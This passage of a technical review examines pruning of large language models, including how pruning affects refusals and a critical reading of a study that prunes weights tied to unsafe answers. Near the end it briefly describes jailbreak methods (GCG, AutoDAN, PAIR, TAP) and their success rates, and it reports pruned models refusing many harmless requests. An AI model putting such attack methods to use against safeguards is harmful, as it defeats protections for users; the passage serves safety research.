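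| Muralidharan and colleagues, hidden size | Number of steps only, then equal retraining | No difference |
| Muralidharan and colleagues, layers | Steps and timing of retraining | One-shot better |
| Muralidharan and colleagues, 15 to 4 billion | Steps and amount of retraining | Two stages better |
| Janusz and colleagues, equal budgets | Steps and timing of retraining | One-shot better up to 80%, iterative above |
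| Lu and colleagues | Steps and amount of retraining | Mixed |

The first three rows come closest to isolating the effect of re-scoring. Their results are compatible because re-scoring gives a better starting point, but enough retraining can make the starting point unimportant. Similarly, Hinostroza and colleagues found that retraining made up for a poor choice of layers after light pruning but not after heavy pruning. They fine-tuned pruned versions of Llama-3-8B on each benchmark and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect). With a quarter of the model removed, pruning by lost accuracy reached 60.5 and pruning by input-output similarity reached 59.6. With half removed, the scores were 42.2 and 31.2.

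They even call randomly chosen layers competitive after fine-tuning at 25%, which is generous, since MMLU accuracy recovered to only 34.6% with random choice, against 61.6% with layers chosen by lost accuracy.

Sparsity therefore matters in every study, but the level at which pruning in steps begins to help varies widely. It is about 80% for ResNet with retraining, while for Llama-2-7B without retraining the benefit is already large at 40%. The percentage itself probably matters less than how badly a single cut damages the network. A small image classifier can lose most of its weights and recover, but removing 40% of Llama-2-7B in one global step more than quadruples its perplexity.

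The unit removed also matters. A whole layer is a large unit, and removing a quarter of a 32-layer model takes only eight decisions, so a single bad one does a lot of damage. GISP makes thousands of smaller decisions, and re-scoring helps it only modestly until the cut is large. None of the table's experiments on billion-weight models zeroes individual weights. Janusz and colleagues do, but mostly in image classifiers, and results from a 33-million-weight story-writing model don't reliably predict those for a model two hundred times its size.

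The type of model and the training data may explain why Janusz and colleagues found that iterative pruning works better for transformers, while Muralidharan and colleagues found the opposite when pruning layers. An image classifier retrains on data for its only task, so each round can restore most of what the last cut removed. A general language model has to recover many abilities at once. Lu and colleagues retrained theirs on about 13 million tokens of instructions, a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train the original. Muralidharan and colleagues used billions of tokens from the original training mix, but removing layers one by one spread those tokens over sixteen different networks.

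If a language model won't be retrained, there is a good case for pruning it in several steps when the cut is heavy, the scores take earlier removals into account and the calibration data resembles the intended use. If the retraining budget is large and the cut is moderate, it usually makes more sense to prune once and use the budget to train the final model. The better choice is least clear for the largest reductions. The 15-to-4-billion result favours pruning to an intermediate size first, but none of these studies compared the two approaches with the same total amount of training.

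## Which abilities pruning damages first

Most comparisons of pruned models so far use perplexity or average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Both measures can stay almost the same while a model loses abilities its users rely on, such as following instructions or finishing a long calculation.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After pruning, it gets 80 of those wrong and 60 of the other 300 right. Accuracy falls by only two percentage points, but 140 answers have changed, and the 60 new correct answers don't help someone who relied on one of the 80 it lost.

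Perplexity also misses errors that build up as a model writes, because researchers measure it by having the model predict each token from correct text that someone else wrote. When the model answers a question, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so one bad choice can make the rest of the answer wrong.

Multiple-choice scores fall slowly partly because random guessing still gets some answers right. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) removed half the weights from two instruction-tuned models and measured how much of its original score each model kept.

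| Model and method | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 83.7% | 68.2% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 85.5% | 73.5% | 47.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda | 90.4% | 92.9% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 93.4% | 94.1% | 76.5% | 68.9% |

They conclude that compression preserves knowledge and damages reasoning. However, the knowledge tests are all multiple-choice, while most of the reasoning tests require a written answer. With Wanda, Llama's score on MMLU, which has four options per question, fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, so it kept 66% of its score. Guessing would give 25%. After subtracting those 25 points, the score fell from 36.4 to 15.6, so the model kept only 43%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems where guessing earns almost nothing, it kept 25% of its score. Reasoning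 still suffered more, but the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. The same adjustment for Qwen gives nearly equal figures, 90% on MMLU and 87% on GSM8K. Qwen's clear loss was on MATH-500, a harder set, where accuracy fell from 75.6% to 42.6%.

The score a model would get by guessing matters even more in *Multilingual Iterative Model Pruning* (Wibowo, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers one at a time, scoring the layers again after each removal. Without retraining, the average over six multilingual tests fell by about a quarter, from 59.0 to 43.6. This understates the loss of ability, because five of the six tests offer only two or three choices. On one of them, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the pruned model scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. On XQuAD, where the model has to write an answer, its score fell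 from 38.8 to 3.2.

Some scores rise as a model gets worse. When Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, removed 60% of the MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, the model's score rose from 0.377 to 0.466 on a truthfulness test that spreads credit over several true and false options. Its score barely changed on a version of the test with a single correct answer. Martra attributes the rise to the damaged model spreading its probability more evenly, which the first version rewards.

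### Recognising an answer and producing it

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in two formats, before and after half its weights were pruned with Wanda. In one format, the model wrote an answer. In the other, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to four options. Of the questions the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still picked it from the options for 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

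Some of those picks must be lucky guesses, but probably not many, since overall multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%. Typically, the first token of the correct answer had dropped to third or fourth place among the model's predictions, so greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, missed it. Greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. When the researchers instead sampled ten answers to each question, at least one was right for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after.

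Wen and colleagues describe such answers as demoted, not erased. This fits Swahili well, where one worked example in the prompt shrank the loss from 23.5 points to 5.5. It fits Bengali and Telugu less well, because ten random answers recovered only 12% of the failures there, and smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer too. Someone who asks the pruned model a question once gets the wrong answer either way, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to repair the model or to remove something by pruning, because a demoted answer is still in the model.

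The same pruning also reduced performance far more in some languages than in others. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili, so testing only in English would have missed nearly all the damage.

### Facts, instructions and maths

In an early study, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities that most benchmarks mix together. Shrinking a model by more than 30% clearly reduced its recall of facts from training, but its ability to use information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a long passage, largely survived a reduction of 60–70%. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, report that Jaiswal and colleagues designed reasoning tasks in 2023 on which pruning beyond 25–30% reduced performance.

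Later results qualify both parts of the finding by Jin and colleagues. The demoted answers in Qwen3-8B suggest that some facts a pruned model fails to state can still be recovered. When Wibowo and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers, the scores that collapsed were on XQuAD, which tests use of the prompt by supplying a passage that contains the answer. The ability to read from the prompt may survive the loss of many scattered weights much better than the loss of whole layers.

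Using information in a prompt is also different from following instructions in it. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned attention heads and MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one pass. At 30% sparsity, the model's score on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model largely lost the ability to write data in a required format. Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions fell more gradually, and measures of language modelling, including perplexity, worsened last.

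Martra's results seem to show the opposite. Llama-3.2-1B improved on IFEval from 0.104 to 0.152 after 40% of its MLP neurons were removed. The 3B model improved from 0.094 to 0.131 with 10% removed, while its GSM8K accuracy fell from 26.8% to 14.2%. But these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so they had little of this ability to lose. A damaged model may also pass some checks by accident, for instance by stopping before a word limit. The two studies are compatible if pruning harms instruction following only in models that had learned it.

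Salim and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of skill is a failure to respond coherently. They flagged answers to GSM8K problems that were highly repetitive or stuck in a loop, and found that the share rose from 0.3% in the original model to 27% at 50% sparsity, averaged over several choices of calibration data. This doesn't explain most of the failures, however. With maths problems as calibration data, only about 10% of the answers were flagged, roughly 20% were correct, and the other 70% were wrong but coherent enough not to be flagged.

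### Reasoning models that don't stop

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, so small errors have more room to accumulate. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned several of these models in one pass and tested them on maths problems that the original models had solved. These are the outcomes for a 7B DeepSeek model on the harder MATH-500 questions.

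| Outcome | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the extra failures at 60% sparsity came from answers that hit the 16,384-token limit. In 41% of these unfinished answers, the correct result had already appeared, typically about 13% of the way through, but the model kept checking its work or repeating itself. On AIME-25, a set of competition problems, quadrupling the limit at 50% sparsity cut the share of unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% but left accuracy almost unchanged.

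When Nguyen and colleagues gave the pruned model the original model's reasoning, it assigned the end-of-thinking marker a probability above 0.92 at the right point, even at 60% sparsity. At 70%, the probability fell to about 0.04. So at moderate sparsity, the model seems able to identify where reasoning should end but has trouble reaching that point by itself. Steering its hidden states towards those of completed answers raised accuracy without changing any weights, which supports this interpretation.

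Still, the evidence does not show that reasoning survives intact. The researchers used text rules to search the unfinished answers for a correct result, and found none in more than half of them. The problems that a pruned model finishes are also probably the easier ones, which inflates its accuracy on them.

Longer answers also reduce the savings from pruning. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K, but its average reasoning length rose from 386 to 799 tokens. Doubling the number of tokens would cancel the savings from halving the compute per token. The same model lost 14 points on the much harder AIME problems.

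### Calibration data decides what survives

If the calibration text comes from novels, a neuron that matters mainly for arithmetic will look unimportant, and the pruning method will remove it. Salim and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by pruning a Llama model using 32 short calibration examples from maths problems, books, or a mixture of both.

| Sparsity | GSM8K, maths | GSM8K, books | GSM8K, mixture | IFEval, maths | IFEval, books | IFEval, mixture |
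|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| 10% | 70.8% | 18.7% | 67.5% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| 30% | 50.6% | 4.2% | 42.2% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 19.6% | 1.5% | 10.5% | 30.9% | 28.1% | 30.5% |

When pruning was calibrated on book text, a 10% cut removed most of the model's ability to do school maths but lowered its IFEval score by only six points and its average on MMLU and science questions by four. This qualifies the paper's headline claim that pruning damages instruction following first. Instruction following declined at about the same rate with all three calibration sets, perhaps because none of them consisted of varied instructions.

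von Rad and colleagues got a similar benefit from more relevant text. They replaced general web text with maths and science questions, and the GSM8K accuracy of a half-pruned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 36.9% to 55%, with knowledge scores preserved. Part of the gain may be specific to the test, since GSM8K was one of the sources for the new calibration set. For reasoning models, *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) goes a step further and calibrates on up to 8,192 tokens of the original model's own working for each problem, so that the scores reflect the text the model will actually write.

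Wibowo and colleagues tested ten calibration languages, using one at a time for both scoring and brief retraining. Indonesian gave the pruned Llama its best average, and English came sixth. The differences between languages were only about two points on average, though, and each result comes from a single run.

None of these studies compares how one-shot and iterative pruning affect individual abilities. There is some reason to expect a difference, because Salim and colleagues found that the importance ranking of the surviving parts changes little after a 10% cut (rank correlation of 0.95–0.98 with the original) and considerably more after a 50% cut (0.69–0.77). But re-scoring those parts on book text would still measure their importance for book text. The XQuAD collapse came from a stepwise method, so repeated scoring evidently doesn't protect every ability.

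### Choosing among trade-offs

Calibrating on a mixture of data produces one model with a single compromise between abilities, while multi-objective pruning produces several models of the same size, each with a different balance. Suppose model A loses 2 points in maths and 12 in Swahili, B loses 5 in each, C loses 12 in maths and 2 in Swahili, and D loses 7 in maths and 8 in Swahili. D is worse than B at both, so there is no reason to choose it. A, B and C form a Pareto set because switching from any one of them to another improves one ability but worsens the other.

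A common way to find such a set is to combine the losses into one number and vary the weights. *GPTailor* (2025), which prunes by cutting and merging layers, uses a method called ParEGO, whose standard form minimises

$$\max_i(\lambda_i f_i) + \alpha\sum_i \lambda_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on task $i$, the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and $\alpha$ is a small constant such as 0.05. With equal weights, A scores 6.35, B 2.75 and C 6.35, so the method picks B. With a weight of 0.8 on maths, the scores are 2.6, 4.25 and 10.1, and it picks A.

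Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective One-Shot Pruning for Large Language Models*, introduce MOSP, a one-shot method that generates a Pareto set of pruned models. The models share a core of weights, and each also keeps some weights specific to the abilities it is meant to prioritise. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods across several models and sparsity levels. We would expect this structure if some weights serve nearly every ability and others serve only a few. That is encouraging for separability, but MOSP is designed to prioritise abilities, not to eliminate them. It also can't protect an ability that isn't among its objectives.

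"Multi-objective" has a second meaning in this field. In *MOONSHOT* (Afriat, 2026), the two objectives are the error in each layer's output and the estimated rise in the training loss. Both measure general damage, so the method produces a single better model and doesn't offer a choice of which abilities to preserve.

### Safety as a side effect

Refusing harmful requests is also an ability, and compression can change it unintentionally. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B by 50%, Llama kept about 101% of its original safety score and Qwen kept 77–78%, even though Qwen kept more of its other abilities. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, so good benchmark results do not indicate whether a model is still safe. The safety score is hard to interpret because it combines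 resistance to misuse with a measure of exaggerated caution. Qwen's lower score could mean that it answers more harmful requests, refuses more harmless ones, or both.

At moderate sparsity, the studies disagree even on whether pruning makes models refuse more or fewer harmful requests. Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers of three chat models. Llama-2 Chat and Vicuna refused more harmful requests at up to 20% sparsity. At 30%, Llama-2 Chat refused fewer than before pruning, and Mistral hardly changed at any level. Attention holds about a third of Llama-2-7B's weights, so the 20% cut removed only about 6% of the whole model. The improvement was also much smaller on a second set of prompts, where refusals rose from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little, but they don't measure whether the pruned models also became more reluctant to answer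 harmless questions.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a steady decline instead. It pruned a 13B vision-language model with Wanda and sorted the model's responses to 420 harmful inputs into three groups.

| Sparsity | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
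| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Counting only harmful answers would make the 50% model look the safest, although its coherent refusals had fallen by nearly half.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that Llama chat models pruned to 50% sparsity complied with harmful requests more often than the originals in most tests. The size of the increase depended on the pruning method and the calibration data. They counted a response as compliance if it lacked phrases typical of a refusal, such as an apology. This rule counts gibberish as compliance, so the largest increases may partly reflect models that had stopped making sense.

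The pruning method matters at moderate sparsity too. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B-chat pruned by 30% had a refusal rate of 57% with a method designed to protect refusals, 38% with a similar method without this protection, and 32% with random pruning.

Safety includes social bias as well as refusal. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that measures of social bias mostly stayed level or rose as pruning increased, even while text quality declined. Fine-tuning made the pruned models' text less toxic but did not reduce the bias.

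### What a before-and-after test needs

A sound test runs the original and pruned models on the same items with the same settings, and reports each ability separately. Besides perplexity, it should cover factual recall, long reasoning, instruction following and every language the users need. Some questions should require a written answer, and multiple-choice scores should be reported with the score expected from guessing. For long answers, the share that the model completes and the average length matter as much as accuracy. At least some of the test material should differ from the calibration text.

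A safety test should count coherent refusals, harmful answers and incoherent outputs separately. It should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to measure over-refusal. If pruning raised refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 90% and refusals of harmless lookalikes from 5% to 40%, a test with only harmful requests would show only the improvement.

Each change needs a confidence interval. If $b$ of $n$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, an approximate 95% interval for the loss of accuracy is

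$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example at the start of this section, $b$ is 80, $c$ is 60 and $n$ is 1,000. The loss is 2.0 points, plus or minus 2.3, so the result is compatible with no overall loss. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, the margin would shrink to 0.7 points.

Safety tests are often small. Hasan and colleagues ran an automated attack on ten requests at each sparsity level. It succeeded four times against the unpruned model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. With zero successes in a hundred attempts, the upper limit would be under 4%.

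These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. A different sample of calibration text can produce a different pruned model, so researchers should repeat the pruning with several samples before attributing a small change to the method.

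## One-pass, greedy and beam pruning of unsafe behaviour

Si and colleagues pruned models to make them safer, whereas in pruning for size any change in safety is a side effect. Their study, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, compares three ways of removing weights that seem linked to unsafe answers: one uniform pass over the whole model, greedy pruning and beam search pruning. The single pass ruined the model's ordinary answers, while the two stepwise methods removed nearly all the unsafe answers and kept most of the quality. This difference may not come from pruning in steps alone, because the single pass also differed from the other two in where it removed weights, and probably in how many it removed.

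### From the model's own answers to a pruned model

The main test model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* calls it a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms, so it had plenty of unsafe behaviour to remove. The method has four stages:

1. Collect the model's own answers to a set of harmful requests, cutting each off at 50 tokens. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labels each answer safe or unsafe, and a list of refusal phrases catches refusals that it flags by mistake. Group similar answers and keep 32 representative ones of each kind.
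2. Score every weight by the ratio of Wanda scores described earlier.
3. Rank the components by how far their top-scoring weights stand out.
4. Cut 10% of the weights from one component, re-score the pruned model and repeat, stopping once at least 3% of the weights are gone.

Si and colleagues use the model's own answers because a request that a public dataset labels unsafe may not draw an unsafe answer from this model. Such a request would not help find the weights responsible for unsafe answers.

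Greedy pruning removes the top-ranked component at each step, while beam search, here with a width of five, compares candidates on validation text. The researchers then choose one of the saved models based on its unsafe rate on harmful requests and its utility on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations.

The printed rule for comparing candidates can't be right. Si and colleagues define

$$L = \text{CE}_{\text{safe}} - \text{CE}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

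where CE is the model's loss on safe or unsafe validation text, and keep the candidates with the highest $L$. Suppose candidate A has a safe loss of 1.2 and an unsafe loss of 4.0, while candidate B has 3.0 and 1.5. A is clearly the better model, since it predicts safe text well and unsafe text badly. But $L$ is −2.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so the rule keeps B. The stated aim is the reverse, and the results would be hard to explain if the code followed the formula, so the sign is probably a misprint.

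Even with the sign corrected, the rule gives damage to safe text no extra weight. A cut that raises the unsafe loss by 2 and the safe loss by 1 scores higher than one that raises the unsafe loss by 0.9 and leaves the safe loss unchanged. The final selection by utility is the main protection against such cuts.

### Results on Mistral-7B

Si and colleagues measured the unsafe rate on the 200 standard harmful requests in *HarmBench* (2024), sampling three answers to each. They don't state the total of 600 answers, but it fits the counts they give, since their 137 unsafe answers before pruning are 22.8% of 600. The over-refusal test uses 100 harmless requests that Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote for *JailbreakBench* (2024), on the same topics as 100 harmful ones. Utility is the average grade, from 1 to 10, that another language model, Gemma 3 27B, gave to answers on MT-Bench, a set of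 general questions.

| Method | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Utility | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 | – |
| One uniform pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 | not given |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 | 455 s |
| Beam search pruning | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 | 2,457 s |
| Preference training (DPO) | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 | not given |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 100% | 8.16 | 1,200 s |
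| Goal prioritisation | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 | – |

The last three rows are the paper's baselines. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Circuit breakers fine-tune a model to produce scrambled output when a request is harmful. Goal prioritisation adds 775 tokens of safety instructions to every request and changes no weights.

The lowest possible grade is 1, so the one-pass model kept only about a quarter of the original model's margin above the minimum. Greedy pruning kept 84% and beam search 87%. In their introduction, Si and colleagues call the loss negligible, which understates a drop of nearly a full point. They also pair the 1% unsafe rate from beam search with the 455-second pruning time from greedy pruning.

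Beam pruning has an advantage over both baselines that eliminated unsafe answers because it refuses fewer harmless requests. But the circuit-breaker baseline is a poor basis for comparison. It refused every harmless request in the over-refusal test, yet had the best utility in the table. On a larger model, Mistral-Nemo, it did not reduce the unsafe rate (24.2% before, 24.3% after).

The comparison also does not include a short safety prompt for this model. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that a four-sentence system prompt made an earlier version refuse all 175 unsafe requests, while its MT-Bench score fell from 6.84 to 6.58. The paper gives no over-refusal rate, which may be high. Si and colleagues tried a one-sentence safety prompt on LLaVA, a related model that also accepts images, and it cut the unsafe rate to 2.49% but made the model refuse 66.3% of harmless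 requests.

### More refusals, wanted and unwanted

Beam pruning raised Mistral-7B's refusals of HarmBench requests from 334 (55.7%) to 559 (93.2%) and cut its unsafe answers from 137 to 7. If both refusal counts use the same list of refusal phrases, the number of answers that were neither refusals nor flagged as unsafe fell by 95, from 129 to 34. Some of those 95 may have been harmful answers that the classifier missed. Others may have been acceptable answers, such as a warning or a general explanation, that the pruned model replaced with refusals.

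Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the losses of individual tokens. In their example, a request for instructions to make a synthetic opioid, pruning hardly changed the model's loss on the request itself. It raised the loss on the first token of an unsafe answer and lowered the loss on a refusal. They conclude that the model still understands such requests but is now more likely to refuse them. One example is weak evidence, but the rise in refusals supports their conclusion.

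Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 22.7% to 46.0%. The calibration data may be partly responsible. The only source the paper names for the calibration answers is a set of unsafe requests. If the safe answers also come from that set, many of them must be refusals, as were 334 of the original model's 463 unflagged HarmBench answers. Dividing by a score computed on refusals protects the weights used for refusing more than those used for ordinary conversation. Adding answers to everyday questions to the safe set would be an easy test of this explanation.

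Some of the over-refusal may come from how refusals are counted. The paper's list of refusal phrases includes "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "as an". The paper doesn't say how it detects refusals of harmless requests, but it probably uses the same list. One of these requests asks for examples of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations, and a helpful answer would almost certainly contain the word "illegal". Chao and colleagues add that some of the requests are borderline, so developers might disagree about whether a model should answer them.

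The average grade for answers to these harmless requests was about 7.7 both before and after beam pruning, which is odd if the model refused twice as many of them afterwards. Either the phrase list counts some good answers as refusals, or the grading model gives polite refusals high grades. The second explanation is also plausible, because the grading model gave the goal-prioritisation baseline 9.95 on harmful requests, where the baseline produced no unsafe answers.

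The phrase list lowers the measured unsafe rate on harmful requests, because an answer counts as unsafe only if Llama Guard flags it and it contains none of the phrases. An answer that says something is illegal and then explains how to do it therefore passes as safe. The classifier tests in *HarmBench* include answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, because many classifiers get them wrong. Chao and colleagues found that a similar phrase-matching rule missed 9.1% of the harmful answers in a set that experts had labelled by hand.

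Llama Guard catches 69% of unsafe text, according to Meta's figures, which Si and colleagues cite. They also checked it against GPT-5 mini and found 84% agreement, which they describe as high consistency. But a judge that labelled every answer safe would agree with Llama Guard on 77% of the original model's answers. The fall from 137 unsafe answers to 7 is probably still real, since the same errors affect both counts. However, because Llama Guard misses some unsafe text, 1.17% probably underestimates how often the pruned model gives a harmful answer.

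### Does beam search beat greedy pruning?

Si and colleagues say that beam search does better than greedy pruning on both safety and utility. Beam search gave 7 unsafe answers out of 600, and greedy pruning gave 10. Their 95% confidence interval for beam search's unsafe rate runs from 0.33% to 2.33%, and greedy pruning's rate of 1.67% is well inside it. Utility differs by 0.17 points, and they give no interval for it. Beam search took 5.4 times as long, so on this evidence greedy pruning is the better choice for Mistral-7B.

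An appendix to the paper gives an idea of the noise in the unsafe rates. It varies the share cut per step, the length of the calibration answers and the number of clusters, one at a time. The standard setting of 10%, 50 tokens and 32 clusters should appear in all three tests, but its unsafe rate is 1.67% in the first and 2.17% in the other two. If these are repeated runs of the same method, they differ by as much as greedy and beam pruning do.

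Besides keeping several models, beam pruning has the advantage of measuring each candidate's loss on validation text, whereas greedy pruning relies on importance scores and never measures the effect of a cut. Testing five candidates per step and keeping only the best would separate the benefit of measuring the loss from the benefit of a wider search.

The appendix test of step size bears more directly on one-shot and iterative pruning.

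| Share cut from a component per step | 1% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 7.50% | 1.67% | 3.83% | 5.00% |

Steps of 1% gave the highest unsafe rate, so finer steps aren't always better. Si and colleagues attribute this to 1% cuts being too small to change the model's behaviour. That makes sense if every run made about the same number of cuts. But if every run continued to the 3% limit, the run with 1% steps would have made about ten times as many cuts as the run with 10% steps and removed just as much in total. Si and colleagues don't say which happened, so the test may vary the total amount removed as well as the step size. They also give no utility figures, so the results don't show which step size does the least harm to other abilities.

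The standard setting's 1.67% is identical to greedy's main HarmBench result, so the researchers probably picked their settings using the same requests they report results on. That would make the Mistral-7B figures slightly optimistic. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) that accompanies the paper, they answer "no" to whether they reported dataset sizes and splits, saying they used all data solely for testing. But the method also uses data to calibrate, to compare beam candidates and to choose the final model. They did compare the wording of the calibration requests with HarmBench and found no near-duplicates.

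### Larger models, other families and jailbreaks

Si and colleagues applied beam pruning to seven more models with the same settings they had found for Mistral-7B, so these results don't have that problem. Mistral-Nemo and Mistral-Small are larger models from the same company. The first row shows results for a compressed version of Mistral-7B that stores each weight in 8 bits.

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after | Utility before | Utility after |
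|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% | 3.83% | 21.0% | 41.0% | 8.13 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% | 4.33% | 17.7% | 25.3% | 8.78 | 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% | 3.83% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 8.90 | 8.06 |
| LLaVA (text and images) | 17.1% | 1.96% | 17.0% | 26.3% | 7.88 | 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.00% | 0.67% | 40.2% | 43.0% | 7.40 | 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% | 1.00% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 7.35 | 6.48 |
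| Llama-3-8B-SimPO | 20.2% | 3.67% | 43.0% | 24.3% | 8.61 | 7.13 |

The unsafe rate fell by at least three quarters in every model, which is good evidence that the method isn't specific to Mistral-7B. Every model also lost utility, from 0.43 points for Qwen to 1.48 for Llama-3. The researchers pruned LLaVA using only text but measured its unsafe rate and utility on separate benchmarks that include images.

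Over-refusal is much less predictable. It barely moved in Qwen, rose by 22.5 points in Gemma and fell by 18.7 points in the Llama-3 model. Preference training had broken the Llama-3 model's original safety training, so it answered many harmful requests and refused many harmless ones. Pruning may have happened to disturb whatever caused it to refuse harmless requests. However, the fall comes from a single pruned model, and its over-refusal rate and utility after pruning (24.3% and 7.13) are the same as figures the paper gives for two other models. That is probably chance, but worth checking before anyone bases a theory on this result.

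The researchers also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to a request, AutoDAN evolves a population of prompts, and PAIR and TAP use a language model to keep rewriting the request. These are the success rates against Mistral-7B.

| Attack | Original | Beam pruning | Circuit breakers | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
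| GCG | 53.2% | 17.5% | 14.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 45.7% | 0.67% | 0% | 2.00% |
| PAIR | 54.0% | 21.8% | 55.7% | 8.33% |
| TAP | 51.2% | 13.5% | 6.70% | 4.33% |

Pruning helps against all four attacks, but a model that gives unsafe answers to 1.17% of plain requests still gives them to 21.8% of requests rewritten by PAIR. On the pruned Llama-3 model, PAIR succeeded 43% of the time. Si and colleagues describe removing the subnetworks responsible for unsafe answers, but these figures fit better with a model that has become less likely to give such answers and can still produce them.

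The true success rates may be higher. The paper describes each attack as adapted to the original Mistral-7B. If the researchers optimised the prompts against that model and reused them on the pruned one, the results are only a lower bound, as Chao and colleagues warn about transferred attacks in general. An attacker with the pruned model could optimise against it directly.

Beam pruning took 96 minutes and 29 GB of memory for Mistral-Nemo, and 4.6 hours and 48 GB for Mistral-Small. This was about half to three quarters of the memory that circuit breakers used. The pruned models run at the same speed as the originals. The paper lists two limitations. Beam search is slow, though a developer runs it only once and, according to the paper, parallel computing could speed it up. The method also scores tokens one by one, so it may miss unsafe behaviour that depends on the wider context. The paper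 doesn't list over-refusal as a limitation.

### How many weights the stepwise methods removed

The paper gives the stopping limit of 3% but not the sparsity of the models it chose, which can be estimated from a list of pruned components. In Mistral-7B, the method pruned 27 components, all either attention output projections or second MLP matrices. The following estimate applies one 10% cut to each component, using the layer sizes that Jiang and colleagues published.

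| Component | Weights in each | Number cut | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output projection | 16.8 million | 18 | 30.2 million |
| Second MLP matrix | 58.7 million | 9 | 52.8 million |
| Total | | 27 | 83.0 million |

According to Mistral AI's model card, the whole model has 7.24 billion weights, so this is about 1.1% of them. A 3% cut would remove 217 million. One explanation for the difference is that the researchers chose a model from partway through the search. Another is that the search cut the same components repeatedly, about 2.6 times each on average, and the list includes each only once. If the first explanation is right, the one-pass model lost 2.6 times as many weights as the models beside it in the results table.

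The larger Mistral models show the same pattern. Attention output projections make up 30 of the 44 components cut in Mistral-Nemo and 43 of the 64 cut in Mistral-Small. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that these projections and the second MLP matrices play a significant role in unsafe behaviour. However, the scoring alone might produce the pattern. These two kinds of matrix take head channels and MLP neurons as input, which tend to be more specialised than the entries of the hidden state. A few specialised features will stand out further from a component's average, and features that stand out rank higher.

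### Steps or targeting?

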